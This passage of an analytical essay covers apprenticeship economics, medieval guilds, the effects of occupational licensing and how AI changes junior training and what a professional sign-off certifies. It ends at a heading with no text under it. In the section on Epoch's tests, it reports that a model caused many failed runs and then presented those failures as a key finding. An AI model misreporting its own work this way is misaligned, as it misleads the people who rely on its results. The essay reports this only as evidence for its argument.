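A master can also keep an apprentice without outside enforcement. In *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013), the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo model a novice who has no money to pay for training and can leave at any time with what he has learned. He stays only because the master has more to teach him. The 2017 version of the paper derives a "1/e rule" for how the master should proceed, where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

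A simplified version shows where the rule comes from. Let X be what a fully trained expert produces in a year, r the annual interest rate and T the length of the apprenticeship in years. The novice works without wages until year T and then earns X a year. He will stay only if that prospect is worth at least as much as leaving now and living on what he can already produce. This limits how much the master can teach him by any given time t. The novice's output can be at most

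x(t) = X × e^(−r(T − t))

The master keeps this output, which is worth a total of T × X × e^(−rT) at the start of the apprenticeship. That total is highest when T equals 1/r. The novice's output on the first day is then X/e, or about 37% of an expert's. The master teaches the novice enough to reach that level without asking for work in return, then makes the novice work for the rest of the training. At an interest rate of 10%, the apprenticeship lasts ten years, even if the novice could learn the whole craft in two.

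This solves the poaching problem at the apprentice's expense. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, find that apprentices who are free to leave work inefficiently hard for low or no wages in return for training. Legal limits on the length and hours of training may be justified even where it survives without a guild.

### When AI does the apprentice's work

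The model depends on a beginner's work being worth something to the master. Garicano's *The AI Becker problem*, published by Silicon Continent, says that law firms can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer who reviews contracts, which more than covers the lawyer's salary. The title refers to the economist Gary Becker, who explained why firms avoid paying for skills that their rivals can use. Garicano argues that if AI reviews the contracts, the firm still risks losing the trainee to a rival but no longer earns anything from the trainee in the meantime.

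Garicano and Rayo add this change to their model in *Training in the Age of AI*. A novice who knows less than the AI has nothing to sell, so training has to begin at a higher level. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) calls this raising the floor. AI can also make fully trained people more productive, which raises the ceiling. The outcome depends on the ratio of a trained person's output with AI to the output of AI alone. If that ratio is above e, apprenticeship is certain to remain worthwhile.

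The 1/e rule explains this threshold. Suppose an expert produces 100 a year and the interest rate is 10%. Without AI, the novice starts at 37 and trains for ten years. If AI alone produces 20, nothing changes, because the novice already starts above that level. If AI alone produces 80, the novice has to start at 80, and the remaining training is worth only a little over two years of unpaid work. In the simplified model, this halves what the master earns from the apprenticeship.

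If AI also doubles the expert's output to 200, the ratio is 2.5. This is still below e, but training lasts about nine years and the master earns twice as much as before AI. So a ratio below e does not always make training less profitable.

Garicano's *AI and the Future of Talent* (2025) warns that apprenticeships are most likely to collapse where taking people on is expensive and the ratio is below e. Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (2026) puts one law firm's spending on student recruitment at nearly $500,000 a year in expenses and lawyers' time, before any student had done billable work.

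The rule is hard to apply because both numbers in the ratio change as models improve. In September 2025, Garicano still described generative AI as good mainly at routine tasks and often short of expert judgment. By May 2026, Claude could do a job the size of the Bun translation, and the floor for such work already seems well above what a new graduate can do.

### What juniors learn with AI

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) notes that the evidence on whether AI reduces junior hiring is mixed. Fewer studies look at what juniors learn once hired. The best-known field study followed 5,179 customer-support agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant. According to Garicano, experienced agents gained little, but novices became 34% more productive and learned faster because the assistant passed on the best agents' methods.

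Nagle (2025) argues in *Our research shows it's a profound strategic error to cut entry-level jobs* that junior workers are likely to get the best results from AI, so companies that stop hiring them are making a mistake. Garicano reconciles such findings with the fall in junior hiring by using a distinction Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the payroll data between using AI as an aid and using it to do tasks outright. Companies often choose to replace people because it saves money sooner.

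Workers can also do better with AI without learning to do the work themselves. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, describes a 2024 experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which people who practised a skill with AI help did much better while they had it, but lost the advantage when they worked without it. The 34% gain among support agents was measured while they had the assistant, so we cannot infer from it how well they would do alone. Whether this matters depends on the job. A support agent may always have the assistant, but a lawyer or programmer who checks an AI's work has to notice when it is wrong.

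Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) warns that law firms could end up with lawyers who supervise AI without the judgment to catch its errors.

Juniors could also learn less because they work for weaker teachers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which novices acquire the skill of the expert they work with. The best experts have more applicants than places, even at zero wages, and novices have no savings to buy one. If AI does half of the routine work, an expert who used to take four novices may take two. The other two go to less skilled experts who previously could not attract anyone. Total output rises and every novice still has a job, but fewer of the next generation are trained by the best experts.

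The effect reverses if AI saves the best experts enough time to run more projects and take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the first outcome better, but this evidence is thin. It includes anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at mid-sized firms that used to struggle to attract them, and no study yet tracks where displaced juniors go.

### Expertise as a shared resource

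Lovett's paper, published in July 2026, extends the poaching problem to a whole profession. It treats a profession's expertise as a commons, like a shared pasture. Every firm depends on hiring experienced people. A firm that stops training juniors keeps all the savings, but every firm in the field shares the future shortage of experts. Firms that continue to train are at a disadvantage because they pay to train people whom other firms can hire.

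The shortage of experts would take years to become obvious, because experienced staff would go on checking AI output competently until they retired. Firms could not then replace them quickly, since recruiting experts from one another would not increase the total number.

Lovett presents this as a prediction. It applies where AI does the work that beginners used to learn from and schools cannot easily replace that experience. Programming may fit, while nursing and the building trades are much less exposed. The argument also depends on AI continuing to need expert supervision. If AI becomes reliable enough to work without it, firms will have less need for new experts, and the case for protecting their training will be much weaker.

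Lovett also draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities often preserve shared resources by deciding who may use them, monitoring use and punishing abuse with penalties that escalate. Craft guilds had rules of all three kinds. Lovett finds such rules largely missing in the most vulnerable fields, particularly those without strong professional licensing.

### Who would pay and who would have to join

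In *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* (January 2026), Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution suggested that white-collar employers train new staff the way hospitals train doctors. A new lawyer's job, for example, would be mainly to learn. Instead of spending years reviewing documents, new lawyers would sit in on negotiations, practise courtroom arguments and gradually take charge of cases. Senior colleagues would supervise them and discuss their decisions afterwards, as senior doctors do with residents.

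In medicine, American taxpayers cover part of the cost of residencies through Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Kinder does not think taxpayers should do the same for lawyers and consultants. She proposes a fund to pay for their residencies, with contributions from firms that automate entry-level jobs. She compares it to a British levy on larger employers' payrolls, which firms can reclaim only by spending the money on approved training.

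Kinder's fund would need to determine which jobs a firm had automated, and a new company that never hired juniors might pay nothing. A payroll levy is easier to collect, but a firm that replaces staff with AI has a smaller payroll and so pays less. A levy on revenue would avoid these problems, though it would also charge firms that use little AI.

Governments can also subsidise training directly. Garicano cites Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. In the invented apprenticeship where AI halves the value of junior work, the master needs 50 over four years to break even. The apprentice's wages come to only 20, so the subsidy would have to cover teaching time as well as wages.

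Contracts are another option. emptysqua.re's *Junior engineers tragedy of the commons*, a programmer's blog post, imagines companies training graduates to oversee AI in return for a commitment to stay for several years. In the same invented case, a fully trained apprentice who still earned 5 a year and produced 20 would have to stay more than three extra years to repay the master's loss. The post predicts that such contracts would work but have a major drawback, because they would stop engineers from moving to better jobs, a freedom it credits with much of Silicon Valley's success.

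Levies and subsidies can pay for training, courts can hear trainees' complaints, and a voluntary certificate can show what trainees have learned, all without requiring practitioners to join a professional body. Poaching is harder to prevent, because a contract between a trainee and an employer does not bind other employers. Garicano suggests that competing firms could form consortiums to share the cost of training, but a firm that stayed out could still hire the people the consortium trained. Only a rule that covers every employer would prevent this.

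A craft guild could make such a rule because its masters were the employers. A professional body for programmers would consist mostly of employees, and the companies that decide whether to train juniors or poach them would not belong to it. On Epstein's theory, compulsory membership for programmers would therefore bind the wrong people. A compulsory levy on employers would come closer to what he thinks guilds did.

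Compulsory membership could do more to improve the quality of teaching. A levy can pay for training places, but it does not require the best experts to take trainees, and in Ide's model the quality of the expert matters as much as the number of jobs. A professional body could require senior members to supervise a trainee as a condition of keeping their licence. But like the guilds, it would have trouble checking how well they taught, and its members might prefer to hire cheaper workers instead. In 1514 the master dyers of Paris cheated their apprentices by agreeing to hire cheaper workers from outside the city.

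## The case that guilds enrich insiders at others' cost

Adam Smith expected any organised trade to behave as the Paris dyers did when they cheated their apprentices. In *Inequalities by the Policy of Europe*, a section of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that when people in one trade meet, even for amusement, their talk ends in "a conspiracy against the public" or in some scheme to raise prices.

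Smith thought such conspiracies needed legal help to get far. In an open trade, an agreement to keep prices up lasts only as long as every trader consents. A guild needs only a majority, which can pass a by-law and punish anyone who breaks it. In Sheffield, a master cutler could take only one apprentice at a time. Within about a year of forming their guild, London's silk weavers limited each master to two. Without such rules, Smith thought, masters and workmen would both earn less, but the public would gain from cheaper goods.

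He also denied that guild discipline improved the work. He thought workmen behaved well because they feared losing their customers, and that an exclusive guild weakened that fear by leaving customers nowhere else to go. He advised anyone who wanted decent work to have it done in the suburbs, beyond the guild's reach, and smuggle it into town.

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the American economist Milton Friedman (1962) made much the same case against modern licensing. He observed that the demand for a licensing law comes from the occupation itself and hardly ever from customers it has harmed. A barber gains a good deal from a law that limits the number of barbers, so he will work to get it passed. Each of his customers spends too little on haircuts to have a reason to travel to the legislature and object.

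Members usually run the licensing system too. According to figures Friedman took from the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, three-quarters of American licensing boards consisted entirely of people who practised the occupation. Their requirements tended to grow. In 1929, none of the 18 states in one survey required barbers to attend barber college, but by the time Gellhorn wrote, states typically required at least 1,000 hours of instruction and an apprenticeship. Other requirements had nothing to do with competence. From 1952, for example, Texas made pharmacists swear that they were not communists.

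Friedman accepted that licensing is better justified when bad work harms people who never chose the practitioner, as when an incompetent doctor starts an epidemic, but he still opposed it, even for doctors. He found certification easier to defend because customers can ignore it, though he thought private bodies could usually provide it without the government.

### What guild privileges cost outsiders

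Ogilvie extends Smith's argument to politics by arguing that guilds shared their rents with rulers. Her database contains 732 observations of guilds offering rulers benefits such as cash, cheap loans, help collecting taxes and military support in return for privileges. In a sample of 43 guilds, she finds that the average guild's yearly spending on lobbying, which produced no goods, equalled 1,759 days of a master's wages, or a year's pay for about six masters working full time.

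Customers paid for the privileges through higher prices. Successful guilds held output to between a third and two-thirds of what their members could have produced. Across all the cases where Ogilvie could compare the two, guild prices were 47% higher than competitive prices. Price records may survive more often where a guild was strong enough to cause complaints, so the figure could overstate the typical effect.

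Guilds also harmed the people they kept out of their trades. Fewer than 1% of guilds admitted women as masters. A master's widow could often carry on his shop, under restrictions, but women from other households could not open one. Most guilds also excluded Jews, members of minority religions, people born outside marriage and former serfs. Some refused the sons of executioners, millers or linen-weavers. In Berne, migrants needed town citizenship before they could join a guild, and the town rejected more than 40% of applications for it between 1584 and 1614.

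Epstein and other defenders of guilds reply that prejudice of this kind existed everywhere, so guilds added little to it. Ogilvie answers that prejudice needs someone to enforce it. Employers and customers who would gain from dealing with a skilled woman have a reason to do so, unless a guild can punish both them and her. Her evidence supports this. Women ran Venice's lace industry, which had no guild and was known for its quality. When some Dutch town governments made their guilds lower entry barriers in the 1750s, many poorer people, especially women, joined the trades, although prejudice had presumably not disappeared.

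### Whether guilds guaranteed quality

Historians such as Gary Richardson and Bo Gustafsson defend guild rules as a protection for buyers. A merchant in a distant market cannot know which weaver made a piece of cloth, but may know the reputation of the weaver's town. Each weaver is then tempted to skimp on quality, because he keeps the savings while the whole town shares the damage to its reputation. Guild inspection can prevent this and so raise the price of all the town's cloth.

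Ogilvie accepts that guilds often regulated quality but doubts that they did it well, because they served their members and so punished them too lightly to deter bad work. A German guild inspector admitted in 1660 that cloth inspections went badly and that "when one says anything about it, one incurs great enmity". Inspectors mostly checked features such as size, which buyers could see for themselves, and wholesale merchants added their own inspections. Guilds also capped what members paid for raw materials and spinning, which gave suppliers a reason to deliver worse materials and spinners a reason to take less care.

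Quality rules could also protect high prices. In 1661 a guild refused to put its seal on one member's cloth because "Old Jacob Zeyher makes absolutely terrible cloths, but sells them very cheap". Zeyher replied that his customers in Offenburg wanted that kind of cloth. In the eighteenth century, the West Riding of Yorkshire built Europe's most successful worsted industry on cheap cloth with no guild inspection.

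Richardson's argument shows why buyers might want an inspector, but an inspector does not need the power to limit the number of weavers. Merchants, towns or states did the inspecting in many successful industries. Smith drew the same distinction when he wrote that buyers could learn much more from the sterling mark on silver and the stamps on linen than from any apprenticeship. Kleiner (2017) similarly says in *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* that government certification in modern occupations can inform customers about a practitioner's quality with less of the monopoly effect of licensing.

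### When rulers opened or closed a trade

If guild privileges held back trade, trade should have grown when rulers removed them and shrunk when rulers imposed them. Ogilvie gives examples of both.

| Place and date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bergen, after 1440 | The Norwegian crown began to cut the privileges of the Hansa, a league of German merchant guilds | Merchants arrived from Holland and trade grew |
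| Coburg, 1618 | Cartwrights and plough-smiths had to join guilds | Cart and plough prices rose immediately |
| Calw, 1650 | The state gave a company of merchant-dyers a monopoly over finishing and exporting worsted cloth | Fewer weavers, women and rural traders took part, and the industry shrank |
| Brno, 1760s | The woollen-weavers' guilds lost control of entry and technology | The industry grew rapidly |
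| Spanish America, 1778 | The merchant guilds lost their monopoly | Legal trade expanded greatly |
| France, 1791 | The state abolished guilds | Tens of thousands of men and women applied to practise trades that guilds had controlled |

The examples all support the same conclusion, and the cases from Coburg and Calw are useful because a general rise in trade would not explain them. But the examples lack comparison groups. Rulers chose when to act, perhaps because trade was already changing. Some of the growth in Spanish America may have been smuggling that had become legal, and some of the French applicants had probably worked illegally before 1791.

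Comparisons between towns also make it hard to isolate the effect of guilds. In a study of 282 German-speaking cities, which Ogilvie cites, population grew more slowly where guilds had more seats on the town council. Guilds may have slowed growth, but craftsmen in a declining town also had more reason to seek protection. Ogilvie notes that landlords, armies and monopolistic merchants harmed the same economies. Modern licensing allows better tests because governments often license an occupation in one place but not in another.

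### Pay and employment in American licensing

The best-known estimate of how much a licence adds to pay comes from a national survey of American workers that Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger published in 2013. People whose jobs required a licence earned about 18% more than people with similar education and experience whose jobs did not. Government certification made much less difference, which suggests that a licence raises pay by keeping others out as well as by signalling skill.

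Such a comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a licence from the qualities of the person who holds it. Someone who completes a long training course and passes an examination may be more able or determined than a worker with the same years of schooling, and might have earned more without the licence. A Cato Institute brief on a similar study by Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner leaves open whether the gains came from restricted supply or from reputations that customers valued. Redbird found no wage gain, which is another reason for caution.

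Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, avoid much of this problem by comparing occupations instead of individuals. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin does not, so they test whether dental assistants in the two states differ by more than general differences between the states would predict. They repeat this comparison across hundreds of occupations, using survey data on more than 600,000 workers. They measure how far a state licenses an occupation by the share of its workers there who report having a licence.

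Going from no licensing to full licensing raises hourly pay by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but reduces employment by 29%. An occupation that would have had 100 workers without licensing has 71 with it. Each of the 71 earns about 18% more in total, but together they earn about 16% less than the 100 would have.

Kleiner and Soltas think these estimates are somewhat too high, because many licensed workers say in the survey that they have no licence. Correcting for this would reduce the estimates by at most 30%, which would put the fall in employment at about 20%. Another Cato Institute brief describes similar findings by Peter Blair and Bobby Chung, who compared places on either side of state borders and concluded that licensing cuts the supply of workers by 17 to 27%.

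Part of the higher pay is compensation for the time and fees a licence requires, rather than rent. Workers in licensed occupations have about 0.4 more years of schooling on average, and they start later than the extra schooling alone would explain. In Kleiner and Soltas's model, higher wages make up for only about 60% of the cost of the required training, so a typical person who enters after a licensing law passes is worse off than if the occupation had stayed unlicensed, despite earning more.

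People who already work in the occupation may do much better. Licensing laws often exempt them from the new requirements, so they get the higher pay without having to do the training. Kleiner and Soltas note that this would explain why existing workers often support licensing. The claim that licensing enriches insiders therefore applies most clearly to people in the occupation when the law passes. Later members may only be earning back part of what they spent to get in.

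If licensing raises the price of a service by $10, customers value the improvement at about $8 and are about $2 worse off. The study infers prices from pay rather than observing them directly, and it infers the value of better service from how much customers still buy. Licensing destroys about 12% of the value that workers and customers together gain from the occupation, and workers bear about 70% of that loss.

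These figures are averages for occupations that some states license and others leave open, such as opticians who fit glasses. They do not apply to doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas find that customers value licensing more in occupations that more states license. If that pattern extends to occupations that every state licenses, licensing raises what customers will pay by 50% and does more good than harm. This is an extrapolation, but it fits poorly with Friedman's opposition to licensing doctors. Kleiner and Soltas assume that customers judge quality correctly and that bad work harms nobody but the customer. Where these assumptions are wrong, as they may be with electrical wiring, their estimates understate the benefits of a licence.

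### Germany's master craftsman requirement

Researchers could test the effects of licensing in Germany because the law changed and they could follow the same workers over time. For decades, anyone running a business in a regulated craft needed the *Meisterbrief*, the master craftsman's certificate. A trained worker without it could still work as an employee. In 2004 the government dropped the requirement for 53 of 94 trades, according to MZES's *Occupational Licensing*, a summary of research at the University of Mannheim. The other 41 trades kept it and serve as the comparison group.

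*Entry Barriers and the Labor Market Outcomes of Incumbent Workers* (Lergetporer, Ruhose and Simon, 2018) uses social security records to compare workers in the opened trades with matched workers elsewhere, before and after the reform. The number of businesses in the opened trades tripled within ten years. Workers who were in those trades before the reform had slower earnings growth and more unemployment than the comparison group.

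Other studies found smaller effects or none. The MZES summary reports no change in average wages or employment, though existing workers may still have suffered losses, since a trade's average also includes newcomers. *Does occupational licensing impact incomes?* (Fredriksen, 2020) compared the incomes of self-employed workers in opened and restricted trades and found no robust effect, although the self-employed should have lost the most if the certificate had been earning them a large rent.

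That fits poorly with the view that entry barriers mainly enrich business owners. But many of the new businesses may have been too small to take much work from established firms. Handwerk BW's *Betriebsstatistik zum 31.12.2020* attributes the later growth in the number of craft businesses in the state of Baden-Württemberg to a few unrestricted occupations in which most owners work alone.

On 14 February 2020 the government brought the requirement back for 12 trades, including tilers, parquet layers and organ builders. In a newly registered business, either the owner or an employed manager must be a master of the trade, according to the leaflet *Wiedereinführung der Meisterpflicht*. The argument for the change was mainly about training. ifh Göttingen (2019), a research institute for the crafts, supported the change to secure the long-term supply of skills, which it believed open entry had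 put at risk.

New registrations of craft businesses in Baden-Württemberg fell by 2.1% in 2020, the first fall in five years, which Handwerk BW attributes mainly to the return of the requirement. The pandemic, which arrived a few weeks after the new law, probably explains little of the fall. Haverkamp, Runst and Proeger (2021), in *Das Handwerk zwischen Corona-Krise und Rückvermeisterung*, found that the pandemic had so far caused no structural damage to the crafts. In the 12 trades, fewer owners gave up their registrations in late 2019, just before the rule returned, perhaps to keep a right that would soon be harder to obtain.

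### Whether customers get better service

Restricting entry might still be justified if it improved the work. Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin, Bradley Larsen and Erik Brynjolfsson tested this with data from an online platform where Americans hire people for home improvements. The platform showed customers whether it had verified a professional's licence, but customers gave more weight to reviews. In places with stricter licensing rules, fewer professionals competed for each job and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the platform again.

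Reviews are a poor guide to faults that appear years later, so this evidence is more convincing for painting than for wiring. Medical records are a more objective measure. Kleiner and three colleagues studied American states that let nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training, treat patients and prescribe drugs without a doctor's supervision. Prices for children's routine check-ups were 3 to 16% lower in those states, and the study found no sign of harm in infant deaths or the cost of malpractice insurance. Doctors' control over these tasks had apparently raised prices without making patients safer.

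Midwifery is a counterexample. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, so D. Mark Anderson and colleagues could compare places that had introduced licensing with places that had not yet done so. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by about 7%. Many midwives then had little formal training, and their patients could not easily judge their skill. In such an occupation, a first basic requirement may do far more good than a further requirement for people who are already well trained.

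### Licences as a signal to employers

Blair and Chung's work suggests that licensing does not always harm disadvantaged people, despite the examples of Friedman's pharmacists and the women excluded from guilds. Their Cato Institute brief reports that licensing reduces the labour supply of white workers considerably but that of black workers much less. In a separate paper on licences as signals, they found that licensing narrowed racial and gender wage gaps among licence holders.

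Their explanation is that an employer who doesn't know whether an applicant has a criminal record, or how well trained he is, may guess from his race. If the applicant holds a licence that people with felony convictions cannot get, the employer knows he has no such conviction. Black men gained most from licences of this kind, because employers had been most likely to suspect them unfairly.

The gain comes partly at the expense of black men with a conviction, since the licence bars them from the occupation. A certificate could provide some of the same information and leave them free to work. Even so, the finding suggests that removing a licence may not help minorities, because some employers may go back to guessing who has a conviction.

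### Employers' power over wages

Defenders of entry limits also argue that the limits correct an existing imbalance. Suppose a town has one hospital, which employs ten nurses at $100 a day. The hospital would have to offer $105 to attract an eleventh, and raise the other ten to the same wage, which would add $155 a day to its wage bill. If the eleventh nurse brought in $130 a day, the hospital would not hire her, even though she would bring in more than her $105 wage.

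If the nurses could insist on $105 for everyone, the hospital would already be paying the first ten that rate. An eleventh would cost the hospital only another $105, so it would hire her, and both pay and employment would rise. Economists call an employer in this position a monopsonist. When an employer has this much power, higher pay need not reduce employment.

But the nurses gain here by bargaining over pay, not by limiting their number. If a licensing rule left only nine nurses in the town, patients would get less care, and the hospital, still with no rival bidding for its staff, could keep paying the lowest wage the nine would accept. A shortage raises pay most reliably when employers compete for workers, and a lone employer doesn't have to. The large fall in employment that Kleiner and Soltas find also suggests that restricted supply matters more in American licensing than any correction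 of employers' power.

Guild history is an even weaker precedent for this argument, because masters used their guilds to hold down wages. Ogilvie reports that one German guild forbade masters to offer workers a hot drink in the evening, in case other masters had to do the same. In some French trades, a guild official chose each journeyman's master so that journeymen could not seek better terms elsewhere.

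The German certificate may have had a similar effect on employees, since workers without one could not leave to set up a business. Dropping the requirement should have strengthened their bargaining position. But Lergetporer and colleagues report that these workers' earnings grew more slowly, so competition from new firms seems to have mattered more.

### Higher pay does not mean a safer job

These studies show that entry barriers often raise members' pay, though by less in Germany than in the United States. They don't show whether a barrier keeps members in work when a machine can do their tasks, because none follows a licensed occupation before and after such a machine arrives. Kleiner and Soltas dated their paper 4 December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared.

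Their 29% figure compares the size of an occupation where it is licensed with its size where it is open, so it does not show that anyone lost or kept a job. The German reform provides better evidence of job loss, because existing workers had more unemployment once the barrier was removed. This is evidence that the barrier had protected them from competition with other people. It would have protected them from a machine only if the law had also reserved their tasks for them.

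If the law does not reserve a job's tasks for licence holders, higher pay can make the job less secure. Suppose a machine that replaces one worker costs $54,000 a year. An employer who pays an unlicensed worker $50,000 would not buy it. If a licence raises that worker's pay by 15%, to $57,500, the machine saves the employer $3,500 a year. A study that reports only the pay premium does not show whether the law would let the employer replace the worker.

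A better test would need a machine that reached licensed and unlicensed workers at the same time. Opticians would be suitable, because 21 of the 50 American states license them. If a machine could fit glasses, researchers could compare how many opticians each group of states lost and check whether differences in their laws on using the machine explained the result. They would also need to count young people who would otherwise have become opticians, since an occupation can shrink without anyone being dismissed.

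Smith also argued that entry barriers harm workers whose trade is in decline. Weaving linen, silk and wool were so alike, he wrote, that a linen or silk weaver could learn to work tolerably in wool within a few days. But if one of the three trades decayed, English apprenticeship law kept its workers out of the other two, and most had to choose between poor relief and common labouring. Modern licences also restrict movement. Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner found that people in occupations with state-specific licensing exams were 36% less likely than others to move between states. A licence may protect the members of one occupation, but it also makes that occupation harder for displaced workers from elsewhere to enter.

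## The case that AI weakens what a professional licence certifies

A licence shows customers that its holder has passed a test of ability. Friedman thought a certificate could show the same thing, but he and the defenders of licensing both assumed that the ability belonged to the person. An engineer may now sign a calculation that a model produced, and the signature does not show how much of the engineer's own judgment went into it.

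The computing researcher Lauri Lovén starts from this problem in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, an opinion piece published in April 2026. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb popularised the view that AI makes prediction cheap while judgment stays scarce. Lovén thinks that view is out of date, because models now rank job applicants, draft diagnoses and write legal briefs at almost no cost per item.

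The claim is that AI has made "competent-looking" judgment abundant. A well-argued opinion used to be fair evidence of a competent author, since few incompetent people could write one. A model can write one whether or not the conclusion is right, and the effort needed to check an opinion has fallen much less than the effort needed to write it. Customers therefore need proof that someone has checked the work. The law still requires a licensed doctor to prescribe and a licensed engineer to approve a bridge, but Lovén argues that licensing has no way to specify what a licence certifies when the substance of the work came from a model.

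### Three things a licence could certify instead

Lovén sketches three alternatives in a sentence or two and says that nobody has worked them out systematically for medicine, law, engineering or accountancy.

One option is a narrower credential for a specific way of working with AI. Aviation offers a precedent, since pilots need a type rating as well as a licence to fly certain aircraft. An engineer might qualify to check bridge designs from one AI system. But an aircraft type stays in service for decades, while AI companies replace their models every few months or even weeks. A rating tied to one model would soon be out of date, so the test would have to cover skills that carry over, such as finding errors in a plausible draft.

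Another option is strict liability for whoever signs. An engineer would then pay for a mistake even if he had been careful, whereas under ordinary negligence law he pays only if he was careless. Suppose one signed report in 500 contains a mistake that costs the client $200,000. The expected cost is $400 a report, which the engineer has to add to the fee or insure against. If an extra hour of checking costs $100 and halves the risk, it cuts the expected cost by $200, so he has a reason to do it without any rule on how long a review should take. Few engineers could pay $200,000 themselves, so the scheme would need compulsory insurance, with premiums that rise for people who sign bad work.

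The last alternative is to audit how people and models work together, much as European financial rules subject investment research to audit. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a method that would suit such an audit. A firm whose staff work with AI never sees how either would have done alone, but it can find out by repeating some tasks with only the person and others with only the AI. The method picks these tasks at random, but favours those where the result is hard to predict and the repetition is cheap. The firm keeps the joint arrangement only if it does better than the person alone and the AI alone. The risk for a profession that accepted such audits is that they might show that the model did better without its members.

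### Whether judgment has become abundant

Research at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, is a good test of the premise because much of it calls for judgment and has no single right answer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models that attempted tasks from the group's own work. The tests began in October with 11 tasks, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). These tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the planning of studies. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. Epoch marked the results against the standards it applies to its staff.

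In the November round, no model met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

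A model whose work scores well on average can still make a serious mistake. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a human employee who handed in any of the October outputs would have had it rejected or sent back for revision.

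These results count against the idea that professional judgment is already abundant, at least in open-ended research. They support Lovén's narrower point that work can look competent when it isn't. AI performance is also changing quickly. The best average was 65% in October, though the two rounds may not be strictly comparable, and Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, on a separate set of freelance projects, the best AI agent matched or beat the work of paid professionals 15.8% of the time, up from 2.5% when the test first appeared.

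### Professionals alone, AI alone and the two together

Even if models fall short of professionals in some fields, a licence holder who works with one may add less than the signature suggests. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI. Each clinician or model gave a probability p that the patient had the condition and scored

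1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the patient had it and 0 if not. In one of the melanoma settings, AI raised the clinicians' average score by 0.084, but they still scored 0.021 below the model alone. The order was the same in all six settings, which covered 8,723 judgments, though some of the differences were too small to be statistically clear.

They cite a programming benchmark with the opposite result. An AI agent alone solved 0.67% of the problems, people alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%. But its designers built the benchmark to test collaboration, and Claude's translation of Bun shows that the agent's low score doesn't indicate how well agents do ordinary programming.

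*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 review of 106 experiments whose results would explain the contrast. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations on tasks where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations on tasks where the AI was better. As models improve, a professional's involvement can therefore go from improving the result to worsening it.

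The experiments in that review used older models, but a more recent trial with doctors suggests the same. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with 2026 models), 101 American doctors each wrote treatment plans for six cases. The cases came from questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. The doctors worked on two cases without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with anything they liked. Specialists had rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and software scored the plans against those ratings.

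AI improved the doctors' plans, but the leading models scored higher on their own. The doctors left out many of the assistant's good suggestions. If they had added every suggestion to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both theirs and the assistant's, so the doctors evidently knew some things the assistant had missed. But they were writing their own plans with AI at hand. Someone who reviews a finished AI draft is less likely to leave out its good ideas and more likely to let its mistakes through.

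### How reviewers come to trust too much

To review a draft properly, an engineer has to establish what the client needed, check the assumptions and sources, and recalculate the parts where a mistake would do most harm. The engineer also has to look for anything missing, which is often the hardest part. Wu and colleagues found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in AI-generated medical plans. A doctor can spot a wrong dose by reading the plan, but to notice that a necessary test is missing, the doctor has to think through the case independently, which can take nearly as long as writing the plan.

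Reviewers who rarely find a mistake tend to check less carefully, especially when short of time. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. Wu and colleagues warn that more capable systems can make this bias worse, because their errors are rarer and harder to see.

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 reports, of which 100 contain a serious mistake, and the reviewer catches 80 of them. Clients receive 20 bad reports. A better model makes serious mistakes in only 20 reports, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches four. Clients now receive 16 bad reports. The number of bad drafts has fallen by 80%, but the number of bad reports reaching clients has fallen by only 20%. Clients see the same signature in both cases, although the reviewer caught 80 bad reports in the first and only four in the second.

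An employer can keep reviewers alert by planting errors in the drafts and counting how many they find. It can also have another model check the work first. In the medical study, teams of models from different companies did better than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own output, probably because the models' mistakes overlapped less. Epoch found that models prefer their own output, which is another reason to use a different company's model as the checker. Each such improvement also leaves less for a human reviewer to do.

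### How many posts a sign-off rule preserves

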